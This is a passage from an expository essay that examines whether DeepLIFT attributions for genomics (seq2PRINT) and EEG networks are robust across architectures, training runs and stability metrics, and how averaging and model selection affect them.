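The benchmark supports using the scores to find binding sites, but is weaker evidence that they are faithful to seq2PRINT. If DeepLIFT always gave a certain motif half the credit it deserved, a second model trained on binding data could learn to double it. The comparison with ChromBPNet also doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the two methods differ in more than their network layers. Hu and colleagues describe seq2PRINT's architecture as flexible, but they used one design for all their results.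 They trained it on five chromosome splits and averaged the five outputs.

They also found 106 motifs by clustering the local patterns in the attributions. Many were already known, which is reassuring, but several had no significant match in a database of known motifs. Checking a second architecture would be most useful for these, because a new motif that appears with only one architecture may be an artifact of that architecture.

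### When the brain plans a movement

In *Inferring Arm Movement Direction from EEG Signals Using Explainable Deep Learning*, Fraternali, Magosso and Borra (2026) used DeepLIFT to study how the brain prepares to reach. Twenty people sat in front of five lights arranged in a semicircle. One light came on to mark the target, and two seconds later a second light signaled the participant to move. Each person made 300 reaches while 60 electrodes recorded their brain activity.

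The researchers tried only one architecture, EEGNet, a small convolutional network that they trained to identify the target from the recording. They trained a separate network for each participant on each of five data splits, for a total of 100 networks per version of the task. Average accuracy was 45% with five targets, 64% with three, and 70% when the network only had to tell near targets from far ones.

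Fraternali and colleagues computed DeepLIFT scores with a reference of zeros, took their absolute values, and averaged them over the test trials, then over the five splits, and finally over the participants. The scores were highest in the first second after the target light came on, at electrodes towards the back of the head. They conclude that the brain encodes direction mainly while it prepares the movement, especially in parietal and parieto-occipital regions.

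Taking absolute values before averaging can make a moment to which the network responds erratically look as important as one to which it responds consistently. For example, if a moment receives scores of 1 and −1 in two trials, its average is 0 when the signs are kept but 1 when they are dropped.

The zero reference raises a more serious doubt, because it tends to give strong signals large scores whatever the network has learned. A separate analysis in the same study found that alpha waves, a common brain rhythm, became stronger just after the target light came on, most of all at parietal and occipital electrodes. The DeepLIFT scores peaked at roughly the same time and place. Even a network whose multipliers were about the same size everywhere would produce a similar peak. Scoring untrained networks on the same recordings would show how much of the map comes from the signal's strength.

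Fraternali and colleagues did not rely on DeepLIFT alone. They replaced part of the recording with zeros and measured the loss of accuracy:

| Part replaced with zeros | Three targets | Near or far |
|---|---|---|
| Two seconds of preparation | 13 points | 9 points |
| Two seconds after the signal to move | 6 points | 3.5 points |

This supports the claim that preparation matters more than movement, but it does not test the more specific claims about the first second or the back of the head. The best support for those comes from the analysis of brain rhythms, which used no neural network. It found differences between targets at parietal and occipital electrodes during preparation, mainly from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds after the light.

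### What agreement rules out

Suppose someone repeated either study with a second architecture and obtained the same answer. How much this should raise our confidence depends on how likely the two networks were to agree if the answer was wrong. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{error} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{error})} \times \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{error})} .$$

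In a hypothetical example, scores from two networks with different architectures agree 90% of the time when an effect is real. If the first network's score came from a quirk of its architecture, the second network's score might agree only 10% of the time, so agreement would multiply the odds that the effect is real by 9. But if the error came from the data, the second network would probably learn it too. The scores might then agree 90% of the time, and agreement would leave the odds unchanged.

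Tn5 data are flawed because the enzyme cuts some DNA sequences more readily than others, whether or not a protein is present. A network trained on uncorrected cuts would learn this bias, and DeepLIFT would correctly highlight the letters involved. Even if ten architectures agreed on those letters, a biologist could still mistake the enzyme's bias for protein binding. Training more architectures on the same data would not fix this. Hu and colleagues instead measured how Tn5 cuts protein-free DNA, trained a separate network to predict the bias, with a correlation of 0.94, and corrected for it. On protein-free DNA, their method produced about a tenth as many false footprints as earlier methods.

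The EEG study had a similar problem, because the networks might have detected the brain's response to the target light instead of the plan to move. Fraternali and colleagues therefore also studied the hand's return to the centre, for which no light distinguished the targets during preparation. New networks trained on the two seconds of preparation for this return were 50% accurate for three targets and 65% for near or far. The original networks scored 58% and 66% when given only the preparation for the outward movement. The DeepLIFT maps were also similar, so the researchers attribute much of the information to the intention to move.

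This control does not fully rule out eye movements. Participants looked towards the target before reaching for it, and looked back to the centre before returning, so where they looked depended on the target in both periods. The researchers took particular care to remove signals produced by the eyes, but that would not remove the brain activity that plans where to look. A second architecture could learn from this activity as easily as EEGNet could. Having participants keep their eyes still would be a better test.

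Scores can also agree because of the attribution method, if it mostly tracks the strength of the signal. Comparing DeepLIFT with another method helps only if the two can fail independently. In the EEG study, the comparison test ran on the same networks as DeepLIFT and replaced parts of the recording with zeros, which DeepLIFT also used as its reference input, so the two methods share some weaknesses.

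Attributions from different networks can also agree because the networks have a common origin. To study blood formation, Hu and colleagues needed models for 1,000 groups of bone marrow cells. They trained one network on all the data and then adjusted it for each group by training a small number of extra weights, which was about 80 times faster than training separate networks and more accurate. If the attributions for many groups highlight the same motif, some of that agreement may come from the original network.

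Experiments that alter cells can provide evidence that agreement between scores cannot. Hu and colleagues compared how footprints changed in cells engineered to lose the protein CTCF with how seq2PRINT predicted they would change when CTCF's motifs were scrambled. The correlation was 0.93 for the average over all sites, though the median for individual sites was 0.66. This tests the model more than it tests DeepLIFT, but it gives biologists a better reason to believe that the highlighted motifs matter in cells.

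### The Explanation Reliability Index

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise*, a preprint from February 2026, proposes a measure of how stable attributions are. Let $E(x)$ be the list of attributions for an input $x$, and let $\tau$ be a small change that ought not to matter, such as a little noise. The drift is the average distance $d$ between the attributions before and after the change, and the index is a simple function of it:

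$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[d(E(x), E(\tau(x)))\big], \qquad \mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)} .$$

The index is 1 when there is no drift, 0.5 when the drift is 1, and close to 0 when the drift is large. Some versions measure the effects of noise, redundant features, shifts in the data and the passage of time. Another compares successive checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training) or networks retrained with new seeds.

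None of these versions covers a change of architecture, but one could use the same formula with the distance between two architectures' attributions. The result would depend heavily on the choice of distance. If two networks give attributions of $(4, 1)$ and $(3, 2)$, the straight-line distance between them is 1.41 and the index is 0.41. Expressing both outputs in units 100 times larger divides the attributions by 100 and raises the index to 0.99. Cosine distance, which ignores size, gives an index of 0.94 in both cases. The preprint reports that the ranking of attribution methods stayed much the same with three different distances, but comparing architectures is harder because their logits may have different scales.

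The experiments included DeepLIFT, with a reference of zeros. They used fully connected networks for EEG data and for recognising physical activities from motion sensors, and an LSTM for forecasting electricity demand in Norway. Each data set had only one architecture, so the results cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of the data.

DeepLIFT's figures are also hard to interpret. For successive checkpoints on the EEG data, the main results list 0.968 as DeepLIFT's drift, which would make the index 0.51. But the appendix treats figures in the same column as reliability scores, and 0.968 would then be nearly perfect.

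The preprint uses the linear model $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with unequal weights and a reference of zeros, to prove that DeepLIFT may treat redundant features unequally. For example, if the weights are 3 and 1 and both features equal 2, the attributions are 6 and 2, even though the two features carry the same information.

The scores describe this model correctly. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also give 6 and 2, because changing the first feature alone has three times the effect of changing the second alone. But the split is arbitrary as evidence about the world, because weights of 1 and 3, or 2 and 2, would give the same predictions whenever the two features are equal. The attributions add up to 8 in all these models, so a scientist can avoid the split by reporting one score for the pair.

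A high index does not show that an explanation is good. According to the preprint, a method that gives every input the same attributions has a perfect index of 1. In one test, gradient times input had an index of only 0.21 for stability over time, but its top features predicted the target well, with an $R^2$ of 0.87. The constant method had an index of 1 and an $R^2$ of about 0.

MCIR, an earlier method by the same group, also has a perfect index for redundant features. It scores each feature by how much information it adds once the other features are known. If two features are identical, neither adds information once the other is known, so both score zero even if together they determine the output. For a scientist looking for causes of a disease, two zeros could be worse than an arbitrary split of the credit between the features.

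The index is also based on the assumption that attributions should stay the same. This is reasonable when a little noise is added, but not when a network has learned to use different features. A low index between two architectures would therefore be a reason not to draw conclusions about the world from either one, but it would not prove that DeepLIFT had misreported them.

### Averaging over models

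A scientist who has several equally accurate networks can average their attributions. This reduces errors that differ between networks but not errors that they share. Suppose each network's score for a feature misses the value that the scientist wants by an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two networks have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the average over $K$ networks then has variance

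$$\sigma^2 \Big( \rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{K} \Big) .$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, averaging five networks reduces the variance to 0.6$\sigma^2$, and averaging 100 only to 0.505$\sigma^2$. More training runs of the same architecture do not lower $\rho$. Adding other architectures may lower it if some of the shared error comes from the architecture and not from the data or the reference.

Average attributions can also describe a model faithfully. If a model's output is the average of five networks' outputs, its last step is a weighted sum with weights of 1/5. Its DeepLIFT attributions are then the average of the five networks' attributions, as long as the reference and rules are the same. seq2PRINT averages five outputs, so the average attributions would describe the model that scientists use if DeepLIFT were applied directly to those outputs. But Hu and colleagues converted the network's output into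 the logarithm of a p-value before computing attributions. That conversion is nonlinear, so averaging before it and averaging after it can give different scores.

The average in the EEG study cannot be interpreted this way. The study computed scores from each network only for the trials left out of its training, so no trial received scores from two networks trained for the same task. Averaging over the splits smooths the map but does not show whether the networks agree. Fraternali and colleagues acknowledge that differences between participants may also have reduced the relevance of some features in the group average. Accuracy varied by up to about 30 percentage points between participants, so their networks may well have relied on different signals.

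### Reporting the spread

Averaging attribution scores across networks can produce a pattern that no single network follows. In this invented example, four equally accurate networks make the same prediction, and features A and B carry the same information.

| Network | A | B | C | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
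| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The average scores make all three features look equally important, but the standard deviations show that only C's score is consistent across networks. They also make A and B look like unreliable findings, even though every network depends heavily on one or the other. Reporting the scores for A and B together solves this, but it requires the scientist to know which features can replace each other.

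The spread also depends on which networks are included. In five-fold cross-validation, any two networks share about three quarters of their training data, so their attributions may vary less than those of networks trained on new participants or new cells. If all the networks have the same architecture, the spread does not show how much the scores would change with another architecture. When there are several architectures, it is best to average the scores within each one before averaging across them. Otherwise, with ten runs of one architecture and two of another, the average would mostly reflect the first.

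### Choosing models by their consistency

A scientist can keep the models whose attributions are most consistent instead of averaging. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* tests this on checkpoints of an LSTM that forecasts electricity demand. In six of ten training runs, the checkpoint with the most consistent attributions also had the lowest validation loss. In the other four, choosing it over the lowest-loss checkpoint raised the loss by at most about 2%.

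This way of choosing between checkpoints that are almost equally accurate takes little compute. But the test compared each checkpoint only with its neighbours in the same run. Attributions change little once the weights have almost stopped changing, whatever the network has learned, so two runs that had learned different features could both look consistent.

Choosing an architecture for its consistency also risks choosing one that is too simple. A linear model usually gives much the same attributions after retraining, but it can't represent an interaction between features. If the features do interact, the linear model describes their real effect less accurately than a less consistent model that captures the interaction.

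Agreement also stops being evidence when the networks were selected for it. If a scientist trains 50 networks and keeps the five whose attributions are most alike, those five will agree even if the other 45 disagree widely. The scientist should therefore report how many networks were equally accurate and how much the attributions differed across all of them. To test whether the agreement is real, the scientist could train new networks, some with other architectures, and compare their attributions with those of the five.
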